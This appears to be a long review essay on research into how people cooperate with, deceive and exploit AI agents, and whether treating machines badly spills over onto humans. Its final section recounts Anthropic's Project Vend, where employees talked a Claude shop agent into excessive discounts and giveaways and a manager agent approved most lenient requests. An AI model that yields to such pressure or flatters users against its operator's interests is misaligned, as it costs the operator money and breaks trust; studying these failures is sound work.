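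AI can reduce cooperation even in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* cites research by Makovi and colleagues (2025) that found people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, found that people contributed less to a shared pot because they knew other members might consult an AI. Everyone in those groups was human, so people weren't exploiting a machine. They felt more distant from members who might use AI and expected them to contribute less.

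### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say which of them matters:

| | Rounds | Conversation | Partners | Cooperation with AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues | One | No | One | Lower when betrayal paid |
| Dvorak and colleagues | One | No | One | Lower |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Repeated | Yes | One | At least as high |
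| *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* | Repeated | No | Three, one labelled AI | Practically equal |

Repetition seems to explain the results of these four studies, but not those of two others. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with a gap in repeated games and none in single ones. In the repeated games run by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots were better than humans at winning cooperation until players learned they were playing bots. Repetition may help only if players risk punishment for betrayal. When a game has a fixed number of rounds, nobody can punish a betrayal in the last one, but when there is always an 80% chance of another round, players never know which round is the last.

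Conversation is a more promising explanation, because adding a single chat changed people's behaviour so much. Anwar and Georgalos cite a study by Niszczota and colleagues (2025) in which conversation also increased cooperation with language models in games played only once, where nobody can retaliate later. This suggests that talking does more than help people coordinate on a profitable routine.

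It may also matter what people stand to gain from betrayal and whom they would hurt. The gap was widest among second players in the Trust game, where betraying the AI was safe and profitable and hurt no identifiable person. There was no gap where betrayal was likely to cost the player money, as in the games with chat, or where it mostly hurt other people, as in the groups. The repeated games in Spain fit this account less well, because people exploited the agent even though it was playing for somebody.

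Researchers could test these explanations separately using a single Trust game, in which the second player has no selfish reason to be fair. They could vary whether the second player talks to the first beforehand, whether the first player is a human or an AI, and whether a person receives the AI's earnings.

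## Why do people show machines less restraint, and when do they not?

Someone who takes more from a machine than from a person may think they owe the machine less, or may mind less about falling short of what they owe. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a formula from economics that separates these possibilities. Suppose a person with £10 gives away *c* pounds when the norm is to give *n*. If *c* is below *n*, the person's satisfaction is

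*u* = (10 − *c*) − *γ*(*n* − *c*)²

The first part is the money the person keeps. The second is the discomfort of giving less than the norm, and *γ* is how strongly the person feels it. Satisfaction is highest when *c* = *n* − 1/(2*γ*), so a person with a norm of £5 and a *γ* of 0.5 gives £4. Halving *γ* would lower the gift to £3, and so would lowering the norm to £4. So we can't tell from what people give whether they have a different norm for machines or care less about breaking the same one.

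Guilt and the fear of being judged would both work through *γ*. Distrust is a separate explanation, but it accounts for little of the gap in the 2021 games. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, people also trusted machines about as much as humans, despite treating them worse.

### Less guilt

Anticipatory guilt, the guilt a person expects to feel after an act, can stop them from acting. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies in which customers were more inclined to behave unethically with AI and robots than with people. Lower anticipatory guilt explained the difference. Customers' views of the agent's warmth, competence and ability to detect cheating did not explain it.

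Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, asked shoppers whether they would report a mistake at the checkout. Shoppers were less willing to report it to an AI checkout or an ordinary self-checkout machine than to a cashier, and they felt less guilt. The researchers tested whether people felt less empathy, thought the error was harder to detect, or thought it was easier to prevent, but none of these explained the result.

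People may feel less guilty toward machines partly because they credit them with some ability to plan and act but very little ability to feel. It is hard to feel guilty about hurting something that you think can't be hurt. Giroux and colleagues add that people treat dealings with AI as a plain exchange in which nobody expects favours, so failing to volunteer one breaks no rule. This explanation, that people apply a different norm to AI, overlaps with the first.

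Guilt also explains why people in several experiments treated a machine better when they knew a person would receive its money. It explains the checkout results less easily, because the shop loses the same amount whether a cashier or a machine handles the sale. Perhaps shoppers worry that the cashier will get the blame, or seeing a cashier reminds them that somebody will bear the loss.

### Nobody there to judge

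People may also show machines less restraint because they behave better in front of anyone who might think badly of them, and don't believe a machine can. This concern for social image could widen the gap between how people treat humans and machines, even when the victim is the same. It also fits the finding that people tell machines fewer lies meant to make themselves look good.

Espartel and colleagues tested this explanation in the luggage and laptop studies. The last column below divides each gap by the standard deviation, so that the studies are comparable:

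| Story | People | With the AI | With the employee | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Luggage claim** | 94 | £807 | £726 | 0.43 |
| **Laptop discount** | 128 | 5.41 | 4.74 | 0.36 |
| **Laptop, with or without an audit** | 241 | 6.56 | 5.87 | 0.28 |
| **Laptop, with or without a reminder of being judged** | 196 | 4.94 | 4.46 | 0.26 |

These effects are small to moderate. All four results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the last falls just short of it, so the evidence is weaker than four agreeing studies might suggest. The figures for the audit study also can't be right as reported, because the paper gives a standard deviation of 2.53 around the average of 6.56, and on a seven-point scale it could not exceed about 1.6. Those averages may be on some other scale.

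In the first laptop study, participants also rated how much they would worry that the chatbot or employee had a bad opinion of them. They expected to worry 0.65 points less with the chatbot. Each point less of worry went with a 0.54-point stronger intention to keep the money. Multiplying these gives 0.35 points, about half of the total 0.67-point gap in intention between the chatbot and the employee.

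Espartel and colleagues conclude that fear of judgement accounts for the whole gap, because the remaining 0.31-point difference was not statistically significant. But with only 128 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The researchers also measured worry rather than varying it, so some people may have decided to keep the money first and then reported little worry about doing so.

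The story also made the employee seem more considerate than the chatbot. The employee, Alex, "responded personally" to the customer's messages and apologised for the inconvenience, while the chatbot processed the request according to "its automated protocol" and did not apologise. Some participants may have been more honest with Alex for that reason, and a more considerate chatbot might have had the same effect.

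The researchers also tested two rival explanations, entitlement and moral disengagement. People who felt entitled to special treatment were keener to keep the money, but dealing with a chatbot did not make people feel more entitled. Moral disengagement, such as blaming the company for its mistake, did not significantly explain the gap, but the estimate was so imprecise that its effect could have been larger than that of fear of judgement. The abstract says the studies also rule out anticipatory guilt, but the paper reports no measure of guilt. Its discussion instead suggests that people may feel less guilty because they feel less judged.

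### Detectability and moral identity

In the audit study, researchers tested what might hold people back when they don't feel judged. Half the participants read that the shop did not audit its discounts, and the rest read that weekly audits would detect any mistake. The researchers also measured moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves.

The audit alone did not change the gap between chatbot and employee. Feeling less judged increased people's intention to keep the money most when they had a weak moral identity and thought the shop would not notice. The effect was weaker if they had a strong moral identity or expected an audit. Espartel and colleagues argue that either conscience or the risk of being caught can be enough to keep a customer honest.

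This idea is plausible and fits the German card experiment, in which students who knew exactly how a machine would check them lied to it no more than to a person. But the statistical support is weak. The estimated joint effect of moral identity and detectability was −0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero.

In the last study, Espartel and colleagues had half the participants first write about a time when they had worried about being judged, to see whether this would make them feel judged by a chatbot too. Average worry about the chatbot's opinion was 1.65 without the reminder and 1.41 with it. The researchers conclude that the worry depends on whether people think the chatbot can judge them, which a reminder can't change. But the reminder didn't increase worry about the employee's opinion either (3.16 without it and 3.07 with it), so it may just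 have been a poor reminder.

As in most studies of dishonest customers, participants were asked what they would do in imagined situations, which can exaggerate the gap. The coin-toss experiment is better evidence for fear of judgement as an explanation because students had a real chance to lie for money.

Guilt and the fear of judgement may each matter in different settings. In the anonymous Trust game, partners never learned who had betrayed them, so players had little reason to fear their opinion. Players still betrayed the AI far more often than they betrayed people, which fits guilt better. In the coin tosses, the money came from the experimenters whether students reported to a person or a machine, so guilt about the loss should have been similar. The students' behaviour still depended on whether a person was listening, which fits the fear of judgement better.

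### Do people have a different norm for machines?

Niszczota and Antoniou measured norms directly by asking 1,153 British adults to rate how appropriate each of the eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds was in a Dictator Game, where one side decides and the other has no say. Some participants rated decisions made by a person, and others rated decisions that a person had delegated to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so they had reason to report what they thought most people would consider appropriate.

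An equal split received the highest average rating in both groups, so the norm was the same. But people rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when the model made them. Even the equal split scored about 0.20 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. The recipient gets £5 from an equal split whoever chooses it, so at least some of this disapproval was probably about letting a model decide. People were also nearly twice as likely to give the top rating to handing over the whole £10 when the model was deciding.

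A second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer. They thought it no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a model than from a person. They also thought it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on somebody's behalf as for that person to reject it directly, which counts against the idea that people expect machines to accept whatever they get.

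People found it more acceptable to reject generous offers when they came from a model, by 0.12 to 0.17 points. Niszczota and Antoniou think this is because people dislike seeing a model give away too much of its user's money. But if the offer is rejected, the user also loses whatever the model had kept for them.

Neither experiment measured how much people think a person should give to a machine, so that norm could still be lower. Ratings may also differ from behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected low offers more often from an AI than from a human. In a 2003 study by Sanfey and colleagues, people reacted more strongly to low offers from humans than from a computer. The technology changed a great deal between the two studies, but the newer one also used repeated games.

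### Servants, partners and other relationships

People may apply some norms to machines and drop others. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults about seven relationships, including friends, colleagues, and customers and sellers. Some participants rated how two humans should treat each other. Others imagined a world ten years ahead and rated how a human and a superintelligent AI should treat each other.

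Participants often resisted applying norms of care and romance to relationships with an AI. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even when the AI was the human's teacher. Other norms barely changed. For example, people ruled out romance between teacher and student whether or not the teacher was human. The norm explanation may therefore be right about some kinds of conduct, such as looking after the other party's welfare, and wrong about others. But these were opinions about an imagined superintelligence, and people may think differently about a chatbot that handles refunds.

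How an operator presents an agent can influence how customers behave toward it. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* (Lei, Xie and Peng, 2025) compared AI agents presented as servants with agents presented as partners. In a field study and four experiments with imagined situations, customers were more inclined to behave unethically with the servant. They also found it easier to excuse their behaviour in advance, which is another instance of moral disengagement. The effect was weaker when customers had a strong moral identity, when the agent looked human, and when others could see what the customer was doing.

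This seems to contradict Espartel and colleagues, who found no significant role for moral disengagement. But they compared a chatbot with a human, while Lei and colleagues compared two AI agents. Calling an agent a servant might give people an excuse to exploit it, even if the fact that it is a machine does not.

People don't always treat machines worse than humans. *Robots with hearts*, by Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi, reviews experiments by Liu and colleagues (2023) on customers whom a restaurant or hotel had excluded. These customers behaved more unethically after a human excluded them than after a robot did. Customers who had not been excluded followed the usual pattern and behaved worse toward the robot. A likely explanation is that people take exclusion more personally when they think it was deliberate. They may hold back more with humans in ordinary dealings but retaliate more when a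 human treats them badly.

### The United States and Japan

In the 2021 study, Americans were much more willing to exploit an AI than a human. Karpus and colleagues repeated two of its games with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments. These are the shares who cooperated:

| | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, second player, United States** | 75% | 34% |
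| **Trust game, second player, Japan** | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, United States** | 49% | 36% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan** | 41% | 42% |

The gap in the Trust game was 41 percentage points in the United States and 10 in Japan. The Japanese gap was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that Japanese people don't exploit machines at all. If the gap seen in Japan across both games were real, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is much stronger for the Trust game than for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance once the comparison is limited to people who expected their partner to cooperate.

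People's feelings about exploiting a cooperative partner followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans rated their guilt at 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. Japanese participants rated their guilt at 2.5 after exploiting an AI, which was not significantly different from their guilt after exploiting a human. They were also less happy than Americans about the money they had won from an AI. These results fit the idea that guilt restrains people, although participants gave these ratings, too, only after they had acted.

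Karpus and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the Japanese participants' stronger guilt. They cite survey evidence that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel emotions. Japanese participants may also worry more about their reputation, even with a machine. Or they may more readily imagine a person who benefits from the AI's success, although there was no such person in these games.

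These results don't show a general contrast between East Asia and the West. The paper cites research in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than one with a human driver. The Japanese and Americans also took part at different times and may have differed in ways other than culture.

### Gender labels

A label can also change how people treat an AI. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, 402 people in Britain played single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a series of partners, each labelled as a human or an AI, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender.

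Overall, participants cooperated with humans 50.7% of the time and with AI 47.8% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their reasons for defecting differed more clearly. About 30% of defections against humans were exploitation, compared with 41% of defections against AI. Multiplying these shares by the defection rates shows how often people exploited or distrusted each kind of partner:

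| Share of all decisions | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated** | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| **Defected, expecting cooperation (exploitation)** | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| **Defected, expecting defection (distrust)** | 34.6% | 30.7% |

People exploited AI partners more, but they also distrusted them less, and the two differences partly cancelled out.

Participants cooperated most with partners labelled female and least with those labelled male, whether the partner was a human or an AI. When they defected against "male" partners, they mostly did so because they expected the partner to defect. Nearly half of the defections against "female" partners were attempts to exploit them, and this motive was most common against "female" AI.

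The female label was also the only one for which cooperation differed significantly between human partners (62.2%) and AI partners (55.0%). This result is tentative because it would not remain significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made, one per label. Men cooperated less with AI (42.7%) than with humans (47.9%), while women cooperated almost equally with both.

The researchers suggest that gender labels may have made the AI seem more human, which could explain why the overall gap was so small. They couldn't test this explanation because every AI in the experiment had a gender label. If they are right, giving an assistant a female name might make people more cooperative, but it could also make it a more attractive target for people who want to exploit it.

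### Do human faces and voices restore restraint?

If people exploit machines because machines don't seem able to feel or judge, making machines more human-like should reduce the exploitation. Kim and colleagues found that human-like features reduced unethical behaviour. Giroux and colleagues found that people were more willing to report an error to an AI checkout than to a plain self-checkout machine, and more willing the more human-like they thought the machine was. They were still less willing to report it to either machine than to a human cashier. An AI checkout also seems more intelligent than a plain one, so comparing the two machines does not isolate the effect of a human appearance.

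The clearest contrary evidence comes from the coin tosses, where recordings of real human voices did not make students noticeably more honest than an online form did. In a separate experiment, signs of agency in a chatbot also did not make people more honest. Espartel and colleagues can't settle the question with their studies, because the chatbots they described had no human-like features. They expect a human-like agent would make people feel more judged, but they haven't tested this.

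Zhou and colleagues found that people liked machines less than humans when the two looked different, but not significantly less when they looked alike. However, people may still exploit a machine they like. If a human appearance made people more generous or moral, the results for generosity and moral conduct should have varied with how human the machines looked. Those results varied too little for the researchers to look for such patterns, although small differences could have gone undetected.

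The disagreement may come partly from what researchers measured. Much of the favourable evidence comes from asking people what they would do in an imagined shop or restaurant, where a description of a human-like robot may lead them to treat it like a person. The recorded voices did not make students more honest when they could earn real money by lying. Human-like avatars kept people polite for longer in real conversations, but politeness takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to give up a gain.

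Among human-like features, a face or a recorded voice changes how a machine seems, while conversation changes what it can do, such as propose a deal or notice an odd answer. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* describes the evidence on human-like emotions, voices and looks as mixed and variable across cultures, but cites a 1996 experiment by Kiesler and colleagues in which a human-like discussion with a computer made people more willing to cooperate with it. The much larger increase after a chat with GPT-5.2 also came from text alone. An operator worried about exploitation therefore seems likely to benefit more from an agent that can discuss terms and respond to what people do than from one with a human face.

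## Does treating machines badly change how people treat each other?

Someone who insults a chatbot may hurt nobody at the time but get used to talking that way, which would harm the people they talk to later. Earp and colleagues worried about this spillover from AI companions. Several experiments have tested whether interacting with a machine changes how people treat the next person they meet.

### Norm leakage

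Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose that people pick up habits of communication with AI and carry them into how they talk to and judge other people. They call this form of spillover "norm leakage". Nass and colleagues described transfer in the other direction, arguing that people bring their social habits to computers.

The proposed process starts with a terse command that works as well as a polite one, which makes courtesy seem like wasted effort. The chatbot complies without taking offence, and the user never has to explain or apologise. Each success makes the next command more likely to be terse, until the user starts addressing colleagues the same way and gets frustrated when they object. An essay from Cambridge University Press (2025) also describes barking orders and getting only "cheerful compliance" back.

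Gu and colleagues think sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, makes this worse. They cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. After a single sycophantic exchange, participants were less willing to patch up a quarrel with another person. This is worrying, but it concerns the effects of being flattered by a chatbot, not of being curt to one.

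The early steps in this account are plausible. Most conversations with AI are blunt, as *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* found, and plain requests work well. The last step, from how people treat machines to how they treat each other, needs more support. Gu and colleagues point out that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home, but people who care about waste would do both anyway.

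### After working with an AI

In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) had participants spend two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photo. They told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Both partners were really GPT-4, with slightly different instructions so that Alex would write like a human. Everyone then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called Taylor, from 1 to 10.

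People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings. The gap was 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.24 for a rating that Taylor would see and 0.21 for one that only the researchers would see. A gap of 0.24 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought they had worked with an AI would give the lower rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect this small would be hard to notice in any one person.

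Tey and colleagues checked some other explanations. The two groups were about equally suspicious that Taylor was a bot. A separate sample of 946 people found the captions from both groups equally funny, so the people who worked with the AI probably hadn't just got used to better jokes.

Participants were more demanding toward the AI than toward Alex and treated it more as a tool, but they were not significantly less polite to it. They also directed their demands at the AI, not at Taylor. Only a harsher judgement seems to have carried over, so the experiments support only part of the norm leakage hypothesis.

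Everyone worked with a partner before rating Taylor's caption, so we can't tell whether working with the AI made people harsher or working with Alex put them in a friendlier mood. If the second explanation is right, the AI did no damage, and the concern would be that people spend less time working with each other.

To find out whether a user's own rudeness matters, researchers have to decide at random who will be rude. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, asked American supervisors to work with ChatGPT on two tasks and to respond to its answers with anger, blame, praise or a neutral tone. Blame meant telling ChatGPT that it should feel ashamed of its work. The supervisors then wrote an email to Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten an important test before a product release. Two people who didn't know how each supervisor had treated ChatGPT rated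 the 151 emails from 1 to 5:

| Tone toward ChatGPT | Negative emotion in the email | Hostility | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blame** | 2.21 | 2.08 | 2.78 |
| **Praise** | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.61 |

This is the most direct evidence that the way people talk to a machine can affect how they talk to a person soon afterwards. However, the paper reports significant differences only between blame and praise, so we can't tell whether blaming ChatGPT made people harsher or praising it made them kinder. It reports no significant difference for anger, which is probably closer to abuse than blame is.

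The email also resembled the earlier tasks, because the supervisors again had to respond to disappointing work. Those who had just told ChatGPT to be ashamed had similar phrases ready for Jamie. They might have shown less hostility in an email about something else, such as arranging a lunch.

### When the machine behaves badly

People may also pass on bad treatment they receive from a machine. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, separated this from the effect of simply playing with a bot. In two experiments with 4,171 Americans in total, each participant played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human. In both cases, a program made the partner's choices. It always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or copied the participant's last move (tit for tat).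 Participants then played ten rounds with a new partner, who was a real human.

People whose first partner had always defected gradually became less cooperative with their new partner than people whose first partner had chosen at random. Those whose first partner had always cooperated or played tit for tat started out more cooperative. These effects did not differ significantly between bots and supposed humans, so the way a machine plays can make people more or less cooperative with each other.

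People also cooperated less with the next human if their first partner had been labeled a "bot", whatever that partner's strategy. In the first experiment, this may have been partly because they suspected that the new partner was a bot too. Harrell and Traeger changed how they paired participants in the second experiment, and people who had played with a "bot" were no longer more suspicious than the others. But their odds of cooperating were still 26% lower. For someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time, that means cooperating about 43% of the time.

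People also cooperated less with the bots themselves, but continued selfish play doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, which remained when the researchers accounted for how often each person had cooperated in the first game. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people feel less empathy when they play with a bot and that this carries over into the next game. In the second experiment, people did report less empathy for a bot partner before they started playing, and this statistically accounted for roughly a third of the later gap. The researchers measured empathy but didn't vary it, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself.

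The bots in these games were pictures of robots that could not talk. A language model might have a different effect, since conversation greatly increased cooperation in the experiments by Anwar and Georgalos.

Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024), in *AI-induced indifference*, looked at whether people would punish wrongdoers. In four experiments with 2,425 people, an AI or a human first gave participants an unfair deal. They then chose whether to give up some of their own reward to punish a different person for acting selfishly. These are the shares who chose to punish:

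| Experiment | After an unfair AI | After an unfair human |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| **2a (a year before ChatGPT's release)** | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| **2b (a year after it)** | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| **3 (real consequences)** | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The last three experiments added a fair player to the choice, so their rates aren't comparable with those in the first. In all four, people were less likely to punish after an AI had treated them unfairly than after a human had. Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed the AI less than a human, so they had less desire to punish injustice afterwards.

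The researchers conclude that unfair AI can make people indifferent to the bad behaviour of others. But unfair treatment by a human may instead make people angry enough to punish the next offender. Harrell and Traeger point out that the experiments included no fair or neutral AI for comparison. The participants also hadn't mistreated the AI, so the results don't show that swearing at a chatbot makes anyone less public-spirited, though they may matter to a company that uses AI to refuse refunds or allocate shifts.

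### Machines that seem to have feelings

People might think less of each other because machines seem more human. In Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024), 195 people watched a two-legged robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more willing to support treating workers poorly, such as by replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale).

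Kim and McGill think that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see machines and humans as more alike, and so think more of machines and less of humans. In another experiment, 280 people read an article that described AI as either good or bad at understanding emotions. They then rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who read that AI was good at understanding emotions rated AI higher than the other group did (41 versus 27) and the average person lower (78 versus 83).

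Both groups then read about dehumanising working conditions at Amazon and chose which $25 gift card they would like if they won a draw. Among those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65% chose Amazon's card, compared with 52% of the other group, who chose Costco's more often. This fits the idea that the first group cared less about the workers. But an enthusiastic article about AI may also have made a technology company more appealing, regardless of what readers thought of its workers.

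The effect reversed when the researchers said the robot had abilities no human has, such as X-ray vision. People who saw that robot dance thought of humans as more human. Kim and McGill think the unusual abilities reminded people that robots and humans belong to different categories.

Participants only watched or read about these machines, so the experiments don't test whether being rude to a machine makes people ruder to each other. Human-like design may keep users polite for longer, but the experiments suggest it may also lower people's opinion of each other if the machine seems to have emotions.

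### Children and voice assistants

Parents worried about this long before ChatGPT. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) describes concerns that children who give orders to a smart speaker will become less polite to people. Amazon responded with a "magic word" feature that rewards children for asking politely. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), though, reviews research in which children often spoke politely to voice assistants and sometimes described them as part of the family.

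Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether children carry habits learned from a device into conversations with people. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, they taught children a new word, "bungo", to speed up an agent when it spoke too slowly. Later, a parent and a researcher also spoke slowly to the children. The study involved 22 families from the Seattle area (University of Washington, 2021).

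Children quickly learned to use the word but were selective about where they used it. They used it playfully with their parents, but only 18% used it with the researcher, The Loh Down on Science reports. The others often waited for the researcher to finish. Hiniker told GeekWire that children took "the socially safe route" with a stranger.

In a group this small, 18% is only about four children. "Bungo" is also an unusual word, so children had an obvious reason to consider whether it was appropriate. A child may be less likely to notice using an ordinary Alexa command, such as "play it again", with a grandparent. Hiniker thinks voice assistants might still influence children in subtle ways.

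The same result raises a doubt about Alexa's magic word feature. If children keep what they learn from a device separate from how they talk to strangers, they may say "please" to Alexa for the reward without saying it more often to people. A good test would give the feature to some families at random, then count how often the children say "please" to other people several weeks later.

For *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin surveyed and observed 274 adults to compare their general politeness with their politeness to digital assistants. They expected that ordering assistants about would affect how people treat each other, but found little reason to think it does, according to BYU Marriott, the business school where Gaskin works. The research was preliminary and covered only college students (Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). A single survey also can't show whether anyone's manners have changed. Even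 if people who were rude to Siri had been ruder in general, they might have been rude before they started using it.

### Does cruelty to machines coarsen character?

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals. He thought that people have no duties to animals themselves, because animals can't reason, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward humans too. In his example, a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work damages his own capacity for kindness, which he needs in his dealings with people.

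This argument extends easily to machines because it doesn't require them to have moral status. In a popular version, Darrow (2016) argues that abusing a digital assistant can teach people to lose their temper in other situations. The abuse can also offend anyone who overhears it, which is a reason for restraint even if the speaker's character never changes.

But Kant's argument relies on sympathy. A dog shows pain, so a person who hurts it has to suppress pity, and may find that easier the next time. A refund chatbot arouses much less pity. The argument is therefore more convincing for cruelty to a robot that cries out or begs than for curt prompts to a chatbot. Many viewers of the videos that Yang and colleagues showed felt distress at the robots, and somebody who learned to enjoy such scenes might well become less sensitive to suffering.

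The usual reply is that people keep different contexts separate. People who play violent video games may kill thousands of characters without wanting to hurt anyone. Decades of research have not shown that these games lead to violent crime, although researchers still disagree about small effects on milder aggression. According to *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, it is unclear whether people's behaviour toward AI assistants affects how they treat people in real life. The "bungo" experiment supports the reply, as does the case of the Chorus user who apologised and behaved normally after discovering that people were writing the messages.

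But chatting with an AI resembles ordinary life more than playing a shooting game does. A customer may argue with a chatbot about a refund, then continue the argument with an employee in the same window. Gu and colleagues expect more spillover between similar situations, so it is likely to appear when an employee takes over from a chatbot. They recommend telling users clearly when a human takes over, and they also propose that models set social limits when users demean them. Companies could test for spillover by randomly assigning customers to start with a chatbot or an employee, then comparing how they address the next employee.

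### Effects over months and years

In the experiments on adults, researchers measured the effects almost immediately. Tey and colleagues don't know how long the effect they found lasts, and suggest that a "cool down" period between using AI and judging another person's work might help. In Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, the benefit of a tit-for-tat partner disappeared about halfway through the next game. The harm from a partner who always defected lasted until the end of that game, which had only ten rounds.

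Longer studies have mostly measured outcomes other than how people treat each other. Gu and colleagues cite a four-week study in which people who used a chatbot more also socialised less with others. The study had no group that went without AI, and people who were already withdrawing from others may have used the chatbot more. Fortune (2026) reports on another four-week experiment, with 12,365 French adults, which found that talking to chatbots may make people lonelier, though lonelier people don't necessarily treat others worse.

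To test norm leakage directly, researchers could randomly assign some people to write courteously to AI for several months and others to use bare commands, then compare the messages they send to colleagues. Comparing heavy and light users of AI would be much less informative, because they differ in their jobs, ages and personalities. Comparing messages from before and after ChatGPT's release would be misleading because, as Gu and colleagues note, messaging apps already encourage people to be brief. Over a long experiment, some users might even become more patient, because chatbots are usually courteous.

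## What happens when users pressure or deceive agents that hold money and permissions?

In most of the experiments so far, the machine could lose only points or small sums, and it could only choose its next move. An agent that runs a shop or manages an inbox can give away stock, spend its operator's money or send private emails to strangers, and users can try to talk it into any of these.

Some attempts to pressure or deceive an agent succeed because it accepts a claim without checking it, such as a customer's statement that head office had approved a discount. Other agents are too eager to please and grant a request that is plainly a bad deal. The damage also depends on permissions, because an operator may have allowed the agent to do far more than its job requires.

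### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company ran with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. A copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, was told to run it at a profit and avoid going bankrupt.

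Claudius chose what to stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the workplace chat service Slack. It could search the web and keep notes on the shop's finances. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. They talked it into issuing many discount codes, and other people then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

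Claudius also offered employees a 25% discount, which eliminates the profit on anything marked up by a third or less, such as an item bought for $3 and priced at $4. When one employee pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Users could get these discounts without deceiving Claudius. Its main failure was that it was too eager to please, and Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant requests. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

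The shop lost money, but persuasion explains only part of the loss. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee's light-hearted request started the craze for cubes, but Claudius set the low prices itself because it hadn't researched what the cubes cost. It also didn't take up a $100 offer for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that it could have bought online for $15. Accepting would have pleased the customer and earned $85, so the mistake was poor business judgement rather than generosity.

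### The second phase

Anthropic then gave the shop newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and better tools. Claudius could now keep records of its customers, see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. It still could not pay suppliers directly, so every purchase required a person. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this phase, says that the business expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

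One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic made many changes during this period, so we can't tell how much each one helped. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so the shop may have done better partly because fewer people were trying to exploit it.

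Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. However, the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of its manager. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

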